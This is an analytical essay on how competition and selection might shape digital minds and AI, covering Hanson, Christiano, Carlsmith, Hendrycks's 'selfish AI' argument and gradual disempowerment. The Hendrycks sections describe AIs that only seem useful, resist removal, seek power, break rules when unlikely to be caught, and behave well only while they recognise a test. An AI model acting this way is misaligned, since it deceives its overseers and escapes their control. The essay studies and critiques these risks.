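Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes at length the general rule that competition for one thing creates opportunities to sacrifice something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others must copy them or die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. Imitation alone can cause this, without copied minds or low wages.

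Alexander also gives four reasons why the world isn't already much worse: excess resources, physical limitations, the fact that competitors often succeed by giving people what they want, and coordination. Digital minds would weaken the first two, because fast copying uses up any surplus and workers who need neither food nor sleep lack limits that even a ruthless employer has to respect today. The third would last only as long as human customers, or minds with similar tastes, had most of the money to spend.

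Critics think Alexander underrates people's decency. The blog Nintil suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That isn't enough in Alexander's own example, where a farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he weighted their losses at 5% of his own, they would count for about $50, and he would still disconnect. The weight would have to be about 30% to change his decision. But the objection is stronger in small groups where people can see and punish cheating, which describes much of ordinary economic life.

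### Does consciousness do useful work?

Selection acts on what a mind does and the resources it uses, so consciousness would disappear under competition only if a mind without it could do the same work with fewer resources, or better work with the same resources. As soon as Bostrom's paper appeared, people disputed whether removing consciousness would give this advantage. On a mailing list in October 2004, Jeff Medina argued that nobody would gain anything by removing subjective experience from a mind, and pointed out that blind people are no more competitive than sighted ones. Michael Wilson (2004) replied that human subjectivity results from poor introspection and irrational shortcuts, so a mind designed without these limits would use its computing power much more efficiently.

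A better design than the human brain would not necessarily be unconscious, though Wilson is probably right that the brain is far from the best possible design. He says that a perfectly rational mind would know more about its own workings than a human does, and on some views such self-knowledge is close to what consciousness is. He also sees enormous room to improve minds that keep their subjectivity, although he thinks they would never be quite as efficient as minds without it.

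If consciousness comes with processing that all capable minds need, it will survive without anyone trying to preserve it, much as floppy ears came with tameness in Belyaev's foxes. But engineers may replace it without noticing if it comes only with the particular way of doing that processing that animals happened to evolve. Consciousness might also do nothing and still use resources, like George Eliot's "idle parasite". Nobody yet knows which of these is true.

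Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else, so the part of a brain that matters for awareness may be fairly small. They also note that many theories of consciousness, when stated precisely enough to apply to computers, would count extremely simple systems as conscious. On those theories it would be hard to build an advanced economy without any consciousness, though minimal awareness in a billing program would hardly be what Bostrom wants to preserve.

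The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes nearly the opposite view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. If so, even a perfect emulation would be unconscious from the start, and competition between people and digital minds could end conscious experience without any outsourcing.

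Bostrom concedes that modules might work well only when they are tailored to one another, which would limit outsourcing. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because finding suppliers and negotiating with them costs money. The same costs might keep some functions inside one mind. But fast communication and common standards would lower these costs, and an integrated mind might still be nothing like a human one.

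### Rest, play and display

At a Malthusian equilibrium, wages only just cover a mind's running cost, so it can't afford even small indulgences. If it spends one hour in every 24 on play that doesn't make it more productive, it earns about 4% less than it costs to run. It could easily afford that hour if wages were ten times the running cost.

Play may bring some gain, since people who rest often work better, and games and conversation can lead to new ideas. Leisure of this kind would survive in Hanson's economy because it pays for itself. Shulman's method weakens this case because a firm could save a copy of a worker on the morning after a good holiday. It could then start that copy a million times, each time with the memory of plenty of rest, without paying for another holiday.

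Leisure could also survive as display. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and people may have developed music, wit and generosity partly for similar reasons. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that display would protect them. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and digital minds can reproduce without them. Digital minds could also hire auditors to verify their qualities directly by inspecting their code or accounts, as lenders today check bank statements rather than expensive watches. Finally, an extravagant display may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed in potlatch ceremonies by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

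The auditing argument works best for qualities that an auditor can measure. Originality and taste are harder to detect by inspecting a mind's code, so a mind that sells ideas might still have to show off these qualities. But this would preserve only the kinds of play that impress buyers.

### Who owns the capital

In the example above, income per unit of capital rises 256-fold while the wage falls to one sixteenth. A woman might earn $50,000 a year from her job and $200 from a fund that owns a small share of everything. After a year of copying with capital fixed, she would earn $3,125 from the job and $51,200 from the fund. She would be slightly better off and could stop working. A neighbor with the same job and no savings would have $3,125. This is why Hanson advised people to diversify their assets before such a transition, and why he thought it could make almost everyone richer, with taxes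 on uploads to compensate the losers.

Bostrom's later picture, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is gloomier. The reading guide *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which most biological humans are idle and very poor, and live on meager savings or state subsidies. The two pictures are compatible if most people start with little capital, or if they divide it among many descendants. A family that doubled in size every generation would use up a 256-fold gain in eight generations.

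Owners could also lose their property. Bostrom expects more productive agents to take resources from less productive ones over time, sometimes by force or by influencing legislation. Shulman and Bostrom add that if digital minds had equal votes, they would soon form a huge majority and could rewrite property rules. If they had equal claims to a basic income, the payment would fall toward the running cost of a digital mind, and a human might not be able to live on it. The obvious response is to limit reproduction.

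Hanson was less worried about revolt. He wrote that short people could gang up on tall people tonight but don't, partly because they fear who might be next and some of their best friends are tall. He thought uploads would respect property if they lived, worked and traded among ordinary people, and that segregating or enslaving them would be unwise. Even Bostrom doubts that a conflict would set all eudaemonic agents against all the others. He thinks shifting alliances are more likely, and that some eudaemonic agents might end up with permanent protection on the winning side. Hanson's analogy is limited, though, because short and tall people are about equally productive and need each other's work, while humans who live on their investments would have much less to offer.

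### Are subsistence lives bad?

Hanson responds to the charge that his future is bleak by arguing that the uploads themselves would disagree. They could have had one rich life but chose to copy themselves and have many poor ones, just as parents choose to have children despite the expense.

Subsistence also means something different for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a mind need not suffer hunger, disease, pollution or old age, and that virtual goods cost far less than houses and cars. The mind's designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, another excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to judge an emulation's life by how they would feel about constant work.

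These points show that a subsistence life could be good, but the uploads' approval is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Selection would have removed most of the people who would have objected, so the survivors' contentment is little evidence that the process was good for everyone it affected. Some copies would never have agreed at all. Hanson warns that a pirate who stole one copy of an upload could torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived for centuries, an economy that deletes most of its workers within hours inflicts that loss on an enormous scale.

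Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst human pains stronger than the greatest pleasures, because an animal can lose its entire future within moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Engineers could reverse this in digital minds by building workers that enjoy their jobs intensely. Competition would favor whichever motive, pain or pleasure, got more work out of the same hardware, and there is no evidence yet that it would be pleasure.

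## From 1998: selection for patience, expansion and appetite for resources

In Hanson's economy of copied minds, the population grows until wages fall to subsistence. A few years later, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what competition would favor in the opposite situation, where almost everything is unclaimed and whoever arrives first keeps it. He modeled colonists spreading from star to star, mainly to explain why astronomers see no trace of aliens, but he thought the same reasoning might apply to humanity's descendants. The model works the same way whether the colonists are people or machines.

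### A race in which everyone spends everything

Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets, gather resources there for a while, and then launch "seeds" toward other oases. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that colonies differ in what they want, and that the expansion goes on long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

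At the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, each colony founds on average

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. R is what the colony has gathered, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose a colony can afford a million seeds and one in a thousand survives. Then G is 1,000, which looks like a great success. But another colony could leave sooner, or build faster and more expensive seeds, and found only ten colonies. Its descendants would still multiply, and they would reach each new oasis before the descendants of the first colony. The same reasoning applies whenever G is above 1. Competition therefore pushes the frontier toward the highest speed at which G equals 1, and there a colony spends everything it has gathered to found, on average, a single new one.

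Colonists at the frontier would use huge amounts of resources to gain small advantages. If only one seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that faces half the risk per mile survives one time in a million, so it is worth up to a million times as much. A colony that kept some of its resources for art or comfort would fall behind.

Most of the colonized universe would lie far behind the frontier, but Hanson doesn't expect much civilization there. Colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The trunks represent resources that take too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight and most of the mass of stars. Slower colonists with other values might live on these resources. Hanson says that neglecting these later waves of colonists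 is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

On a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson told the computer engineer Wei Dai that an agreement among colonists to slow down would be difficult to police, because the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

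The model also depends on selection over many generations. *Space races*, a reply from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which allows for many generations. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, there may be only a few, whereas a type that leaves 1% more descendants per generation needs about 700 generations to grow a thousandfold relative to its rivals.

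The speed of light limits how far anyone can pull ahead, but it doesn't limit how much energy they might use trying. A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99%, and is 0.9% faster. Most people would think the gain nowhere near worth the extra energy, but colonists at Hanson's frontier would accept the trade if they had enough energy to make it.

### Competition also favors patience

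These colonists are wasteful but patient. Hanson finds that once the wave of colonization has become steady, they will wait any length of time for a return that keeps up with the wave. In a later blog post, *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that competition favors patience more generally. Animals evolved to plan a few moves in a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and organizations now plan a few years ahead. If competition continues, he expects that actors who care about the distant future and can plan for it will eventually emerge and dominate.

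Hanson welcomes this because he thinks neglect of the long run is arguably the world's biggest problem today. He suggests that if ordinary people can't learn to take a long view, we could release some organizations from tight human control and let selection reward those that plan well. He admits he is wary of creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of people alive today, but he fears the alternative is a future that everyone neglects.

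Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 5% a year values $105 next year about as much as $100 now. Biological evolution seems to have left people with a positive rate. The anthropologist Alan Rogers calculated in 1994 that natural selection should produce a long-term interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. The rough reason is that a child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit one generation away counts for half as much. This reason doesn't apply to a digital mind whose successors are exact copies.

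The argument for patience draws on an economic result from Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They studied economies in which people differ in patience and in what they expect to happen. A consumer "vanishes" if their share of consumption shrinks toward zero. When markets are complete (people can trade claims on every possible event), only discount rates and beliefs determine who vanishes.

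A simple case shows why. Suppose each saver values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to what they already spend. A saver who multiplies the value of each later year by β then spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every year, and divides their bets according to the probabilities they believe in. After t years, the ratio of two savers' wealth is

starting ratio × (β₁ / β₂)^t × (p₁ / p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each saver gave to the events that actually happened. If they hold the same beliefs but one spends 2% of her wealth each year and the other 3%, the first is 2.8 times as rich after a century and about 28,000 times as rich after a millennium.

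Accuracy works in the same way. Suppose two equally patient savers bet on a fair coin, one believing that heads has a 50% chance and the other 60%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the accurate saver is 7.7 times as rich as the other. But enough patience can make up for a false belief. A mistaken saver who spends 2% of her wealth per toss keeps pace almost exactly with an accurate one who spends 4%. Blume and Easley also show that, other things being equal, the market favors people who learn by Bayes' rule and didn't rule out the truth at the start, especially those with fewer unknown quantities to learn about, since people lose bets while they are learning.

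These results depend on the strong assumptions that nobody steals or levies taxes and that each saver either lives forever or has heirs with the same patience. Real markets are also incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that their conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. People with inaccurate beliefs may then survive, and other differences between traders can matter. Blume and Easley later found that even in complete markets, the earlier conditions for survival do not guarantee it.

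The formula does not depend on what the savers buy. Selection would affect two equally patient and accurate savers in the same way, even if one spent her income on hospitals and the other on paperclips.

### Expand first, spend later

Whether competition erodes a value depends on whether holding it slows growth continually or only once. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and the first grows at 5% a year. If the second lineage's values slow its growth continually, it might grow at only 4% a year. If they slow it only once, it might lose 1% of its wealth at the start and then grow at 5% too.

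| Years later | Its share of combined wealth if it grows at 4% | Its share after a single 1% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 27.7% | 49.7% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 49.7% |

The slower-growing lineage is behind by a factor of 2.6 after a century and about 14,000 after a millennium, while the lineage that gave up resources only once stays 1% behind forever. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore has a reason to postpone spending on it. This is the main reply to Hanson's bleak picture of the frontier.

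Shulman replied in 2012 by imagining a race between two civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' methods until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, then start creating happy lives. Their probes need to carry only a little extra information about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind and, at nearly the speed of light, arrive about four days late.

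In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would become crushing. But the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition to settle them must end. The Eudaimonians would still burn resources near the frontier, like the Locusts, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled. Hanson replied that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

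In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that natural selection favors patience but not self-interest as such. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has the same reasons to survive and gather resources as someone who wants it full of copies of himself.

History seems to be evidence against this, and Christiano gives two explanations. Animals don't reason backward from distant goals, so they had to evolve direct drives to eat and reproduce. People also can't pass on their values reliably. A charitable foundation, for example, can grow only by hiring, and its values drift toward those of the people available to hire. If machines could choose their successors' values precisely, both obstacles would disappear.

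Christiano expects selection to favor fairly good values, because people tend to be more altruistic about the far future than about next week. He guesses that a bargain among humanity's long-term preferences would be worse than his own ideal by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. This is the more speculative part of his case. The same selection would also favor a dictator or religious fanatic who plans patiently for the long run.

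*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea directly to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The term comes from game theory, and "stealing" here means imitation. Christiano introduced the assumption for the sake of argument, so its exceptions matter as much as its logic.

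### When good values can't copy the winning strategy

Some values restrict the means an agent will use. An agent that refuses to lie or exploit others can't copy a strategy that relies on doing so, and it is at a disadvantage as long as the competition lasts. Waiting to act on its values until after it has expanded doesn't help if the expansion itself causes the harm. For example, if the fastest way to grow uses billions of suffering workers, a good outcome a million years later doesn't undo their suffering.

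Other values need resources early, because people alive now need food and protection. The resulting disadvantage is limited if the need doesn't grow with wealth. Suppose a lineage that could grow at 5% a year pays 1% of its initial wealth every year, forever, to look after a fixed number of people. The payments shrink relative to its wealth, and it ends up 20% behind a rival that pays nothing. The decline to 0.007% happens only if spending keeps pace with wealth.

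An early loss can still be disastrous if it is large or badly timed. In the discussion of Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage for AIs with bad aims could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also worried that an AI that defers to its user will carry out the user's mistakes, and that rivals will exploit those mistakes. Christiano shared some of this concern. People might, for instance, hand resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

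A race for unclaimed territory is harsher than a contest over wealth. If two fleets leave the same place and one is 1% slower, it arrives second everywhere and may get nothing. Shulman's probes lose so little because he assumes that the handicap is tiny and the two civilizations start some distance apart. People who want to think carefully before launching anything would be delayed by much more than four days.

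In a conflict, an agent that cares about fragile humans has to defend them, and an enemy can threaten them to extract concessions. A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, has no one to protect. It may have factories to lose, but it could perhaps rebuild them.

The plan to spend later also requires a lasting commitment. Agents who value expansion for its own sake need no such commitment, while everyone else must make sure that their successors eventually stop expanding. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of preserving the plan, the chance that it survives 1,000 generations is 37%. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make accidental changes extremely rare, which is probably right for stored files. But AI developers also train new models, and they can't yet guarantee that a new model will have the aims they intended.

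### Locusts and the limits of bargaining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith brought these exceptions together in a July 2025 talk (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). He accepts that human labor won't be competitive in the long run, but he separates labor from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a guard to protect her children, and people could likewise have AIs compete on their behalf. He asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if everyone had equally capable AIs that did what they wanted.

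Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards. For example, colonists might burn galaxies to keep up with one another even though they would all rather go slowly. They would all benefit from an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them reach one.

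The second problem is that some competitors may value the race for its own sake. Carlsmith calls these "locusts" and imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A bargain is possible with a paperclip maximizer, because it would want to save the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust would gain nothing from a truce. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining this kind of competition a good deal, though he also finds the necessary degree of control frightening.

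He also considers whether a world of locusts would be as empty as people fear. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they might be highly intelligent, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. He thinks their world could still be very bad, and that the risk is high enough that nobody should simply let the competition run.

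When an audience member questioned how general the argument was, Carlsmith conceded that he had chosen the competitor to suit it. Good values only need to beat the rivals that appear, not every imaginable one. It might be possible to prevent anyone from creating locusts. But he thinks there is gradual pressure toward them, because agents that start to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that treat it as a means.

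Essays published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organization, address what the survivors would do with their resources. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that there is "no easy eutopia", meaning that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value people could achieve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) cautions that a great future isn't necessarily very unlikely as a result. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. The comparison helps only if people who aim at a good future still control substantial resources when the time comes to build it. Patience could keep people in the competition, but it doesn't make them aim at a good future.

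### After everything has an owner

Selection for speed should end when there is nothing left to claim, and exponential growth in resources must end much sooner. A thousand years of growth at 5% a year would multiply wealth by more than 10²¹. Hanson puts the number of star systems we can see at over 10²⁰, but nobody could travel farther than 1,000 light-years in that time. At a constant speed, the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of time. A civilization that expands 1% more slowly than another still reaches 97% as much space if its path is clear, so the factor of 14,000 applies only while exponential growth lasts.

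The outcome depends partly on whether owners can defend their territory using few resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that they could, because an attacker has to send forces across enormous distances. He therefore estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. But he also thought there was around a 40% chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. An agent with few resources could then destroy everyone else's, however well defended.

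Secure borders wouldn't stop selection through trade. Blume and Easley's results hold in economies whose total wealth doesn't grow, so patient owners could keep buying out impatient ones even after every galaxy had been claimed. An owner could escape this by living on a fixed income and never selling capital, but its successors would have to follow the same rule.

Selection could also continue inside each territory. A civilization might hold its borders for a billion years while the agents within it competed for computing power, and its values could change as completely as if an enemy had conquered it. For selection to stop, owners would have to be secure from attack, keep their capital and control copying within their territory. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could stop selection at every level, and he isn't sure it would be desirable, since a world without competition might stop learning.

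Christiano's optimism also depends on how the earlier transition to machine intelligence goes. In replies to readers in 2013, he acknowledged that values could change in important ways during that transition, a possibility his argument hadn't addressed. He put the chance that people would handle the transition well at between 50% and 90%.

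## 2023: the argument that natural selection favors selfish AI

Christiano's argument about patience mostly concerns the time after the transition to machine intelligence. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is worried about the transition itself. In March 2023 he argued that competition among companies and among countries would shape which AIs gain influence, and that the winners would tend to put their own spread ahead of people's interests. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

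1. Advanced AIs will vary, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition may be strong enough for this selection to outweigh developers' efforts to make AIs safe.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and the exceptions in nature mostly won't extend to the way AIs treat people.
4. Therefore, the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

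In his lecture slides, Hendrycks states without qualification that advanced AIs "will be selfish", but in the paper he usually says that this is likely or could happen.

### Why selection would act on AIs

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than one dominant system, because armies, companies and individuals want different things and will adapt AIs to their own purposes. A varied group of systems also tends to be more accurate than a single one. People would add variety to a group of AIs, so Hendrycks considers whether this would give them a lasting role. He thinks it might at first, but he compares including people later on to adding toddlers to a jury, which wouldn't improve its verdicts.

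He calls inheritance "retention" and thinks AI development easily provides it, since a new system only has to resemble an earlier one. This holds even when progress is very fast, because a large change over a year can consist of many small steps.

Products differ in fitness because people adopt some more than others, and competitors copy whatever sells. Hendrycks's most detailed example is the web browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a monopoly, but it became slow and insecure, and users left for Google's Chrome. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

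Lewontin's three conditions don't determine which traits natural selection favors. Browsers meet all three, and users ended up with better browsers. Hendrycks claims that because the conditions guarantee natural selection, only its intensity remains in doubt, but its direction is also in doubt. In terms of the Price equation, he still has to show that the covariance between selfishness and fitness is positive.

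### The traits he expects to spread

Some traits on Hendrycks's list are good for people. Useful AIs will spread because people want them, but an AI that only appears useful can spread too. Developers train AIs by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, so when people are mistaken, the training rewards AIs for agreeing with them.

Hendrycks also expects selection to favor self-preservation. When a company cuts costs, it will probably switch off an AI that is easy to remove and keep one that is built into its daily operations. AIs that are hard to remove would therefore become more common, even if none of them wanted to survive. Power-seeking could spread because an AI with more money, information and influence can do more for its owner, which makes other people want one like it.

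He goes further and suggests that AIs able to edit their own values might come to value fitness above everything else, because those that valued anything else would lose. Christiano argues that patient agents can spread first and act on their values later, which counts against this suggestion unless those values restrict an agent's methods or require it to use resources early.

### Fewer constraints, more options

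Restrictions on methods are central to Hendrycks's case. He imagines companies that give their AIs open-ended goals with a constraint. A responsible company might use "don't break the law", while a less responsible one might use "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI under the looser rule has every option the law-abiding one has, plus some others. Its best plan is therefore at least as good, so an AI that chooses well can only gain from the extra freedom.

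The size of the gain depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns an extra $100 and detection costs $5,000. The shortcut pays on average only if the chance of detection is below 2%. An AI that estimates this chance correctly takes the profitable shortcuts and leaves the rest. But if it thinks the chance is 1% when it is 5%, it takes the shortcut and loses $150 on average each time. The looser rule can also hurt an AI if customers can tell which rule it follows and prefer to deal with law-abiding AIs.

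Hendrycks doubts that testing would remove such AIs. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so its cars could pass without being clean. An AI that recognizes a test could likewise behave well until the test is over. Developers who kept only the AIs that passed would then be selecting partly for the ability to recognize tests.

### How people lose control of selection

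In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and suggesting purchases. After months without errors, it controls the inbox and can spend the company's money. Then it gets open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign. The executive sees that companies with stricter limits on AI are falling behind, and so gives the assistant more control.

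This delegation weakens human selection, because an executive who sees only results can't choose between AIs by their methods. AIs also take over more of the design of new AIs, and generations get shorter. If AIs change 1,000 times an hour, a team that can examine ten new versions a day can check only one in 2,400. Selfish AIs would then spread more easily, and Hendrycks expects them to encourage people to delegate even more.

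People might go along with this even if they understood the danger. He describes military leaders who believe they will certainly lose a war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and who estimate a 10% risk of losing control if they do. They may well accept that risk, and so may the other side.

However, the executive's story depends on those months without errors. A single expensive mistake might persuade the company to bring back human checks, so the cycle is most likely to continue where the harm is hard to see or falls on someone outside the company.

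### Evidence and illustration

The paper's best-supported claim is that some selection will act on AIs, since this follows from ordinary facts about how people develop and adopt them. The evidence that competition erodes safety is more mixed. Hendrycks contrasts later systems with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas later systems learn for themselves, and even their developers don't fully understand them. This trend is real and shows that developers will accept less transparency in return for better performance, but it doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish.

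His social media example fits his argument better. Platforms keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the others, so the most addictive designs spread even if users would prefer to spend less time on the platforms. He doesn't measure how strong the effect is, though.

Hendrycks supports the claim that selection produces selfishness mainly with examples of animals and hypothetical companies. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. A business that steals trade secrets without getting caught will probably outperform an honest rival. These examples show that selection can favor selfishness, but not how often it would do so among systems that people choose, monitor and retrain. Hendrycks also reviews the sources of altruism in nature and concludes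 that most of them would not make AIs altruistic toward people.

His broad definition of selfishness makes this claim easier to defend. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if it has no concept of humans. By that standard, the power loom was selfish because it put weavers out of work. Selection will plausibly favor such AIs, but they are much less alarming than AIs that deceive people and seize power, and the claim that selection will favor that second kind needs separate evidence.

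### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and he couldn't see why a series of verbal arguments justified so much confidence. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, so Hendrycks should build one, and he suggested two things to include in it.

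The first was that people will do the selecting, at least early on. They already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it pleased them more, and most people don't want ruthless assistants. Suppose that careless assistants spread 10% faster than careful ones, as in the earlier example, but users drop some of the careless ones in each generation before anyone copies them. Dropping one in eleven again cancels the advantage. If users drop fewer than that, careless assistants take over completely instead of settling at a fixed share, because dropping them doesn't add any careful ones. Cowen's optimism therefore makes most sense if users are good at catching carelessness. Hendrycks has reason to expect users to get worse at it, because he thinks AIs will know more than their users and get better at seeming useful. Users may also keep an assistant whose carelessness harms only other people.

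Cowen also suggested that people could control AIs through contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff. In economic theory, this can work perfectly if the worker is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average reward. A risk-averse worker would do less than the employer wants, but usually still a fair amount. If AIs did nothing useful, people might stop investing in them. But such contracts work only if the AI wants the reward and has something to lose, and an AI that owns nothing can't pay for a billion dollars of damage.

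In an appendix to the paper, Hendrycks responds to the point about human choice by arguing that competition severely limits what people can choose, so when a company selects an AI to stay competitive, natural selection is effectively at work. This is a fair reply to the view that human involvement makes AI safe, but it does not answer Cowen's question about what customers want, since a company usually stays competitive by pleasing its customers. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, later developed a fuller critique of the analogy with natural selection.

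### What Hendrycks has said since

In June 2023, Hendrycks and two co-authors repeated the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, where they call it an "unfortunate truth" that AIs will be fitter than humans. Hendrycks took up related questions in ethics in *Eigenism* (May 2026), where he proposed treating an AI's identity as a pattern of information that other systems can share to varying degrees. He uses this to work out what an AI has reason to care about when people can copy, pause or merge it. In his 2023 argument, he had already given shared information as a reason to expect AIs to favor one another over people.

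Utilitarians believe that people should maximize total wellbeing, and Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) that those at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. This danger comes from what some people want, so it would remain even if selection among AIs were weak.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if AIs aren't selfish and nobody wants it to happen. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this case in 2025, calling the process "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they contrast it with a sudden loss of human control. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* suggested that gradual disempowerment might be the hardest scenario to stop.

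Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, companies and other institutions serve people for two reasons. People influence them directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which limits how badly they can neglect them. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions that rely less on people will outcompete those that rely on them more. As these less reliant institutions spread, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

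For example, a government might get 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half of all workers would then cost it 40% of its revenue while it lasted. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and wages provided only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. The government could then ignore the strikers much more easily, even if every AI in the country were honest and obedient. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, as when companies with few employees use their wealth to influence legislation.

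| | Selfish AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What competition selects | AI agents and designs | Companies, governments and other institutions |
| What spreads | Deception, self-preservation and power-seeking, along with usefulness | Ways of operating that need fewer people |
| Whether AIs must act against their owners' wishes | In the most dangerous cases | No |
| Why people lose influence | AIs gain power that people can't take back | Institutions no longer need people |
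| What would prevent it | Reliable ways to detect and remove harmful AIs | Rights and powers that don't depend on people's work |

Both arguments assume strong competition, AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, and a failure to agree on limits. They also overlap more than the table shows. An AI that takes someone's job is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, and he warns in his 2023 paper that helpful AIs could leave people weak and dependent while doing only what people told them to.

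Gradual disempowerment assumes less about how AIs behave, so evidence that they are honest would do little to refute it, but it assumes more about politics. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have a lot of influence because they vote and own property. It isn't clear that everyone else would lose these powers if they stopped working. However, today's workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire, and a fully automated economy would have no such workers.

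*Why do we need social singularity?* raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress while institutions still need people enough to listen to them.

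## Whether selection among AIs would preserve cooperation and morality

In a 2023 paper, Hendrycks accepts that evolution can favor helping others, but he argues that the mechanisms behind this would mostly make AIs cooperate with one another and leave people out. He is responding to the objection that natural selection produced people, who are often kind, so selection might produce kind AIs too. People give blood, for example, and help strangers they will never meet again.

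### When helping pays

Suppose a cooperator gives up some fitness to raise someone else's by a larger amount, while a defector gives up nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors receive as much help as cooperators without giving any, so they spread. Helping can evolve only if the benefits go mainly to other helpers.

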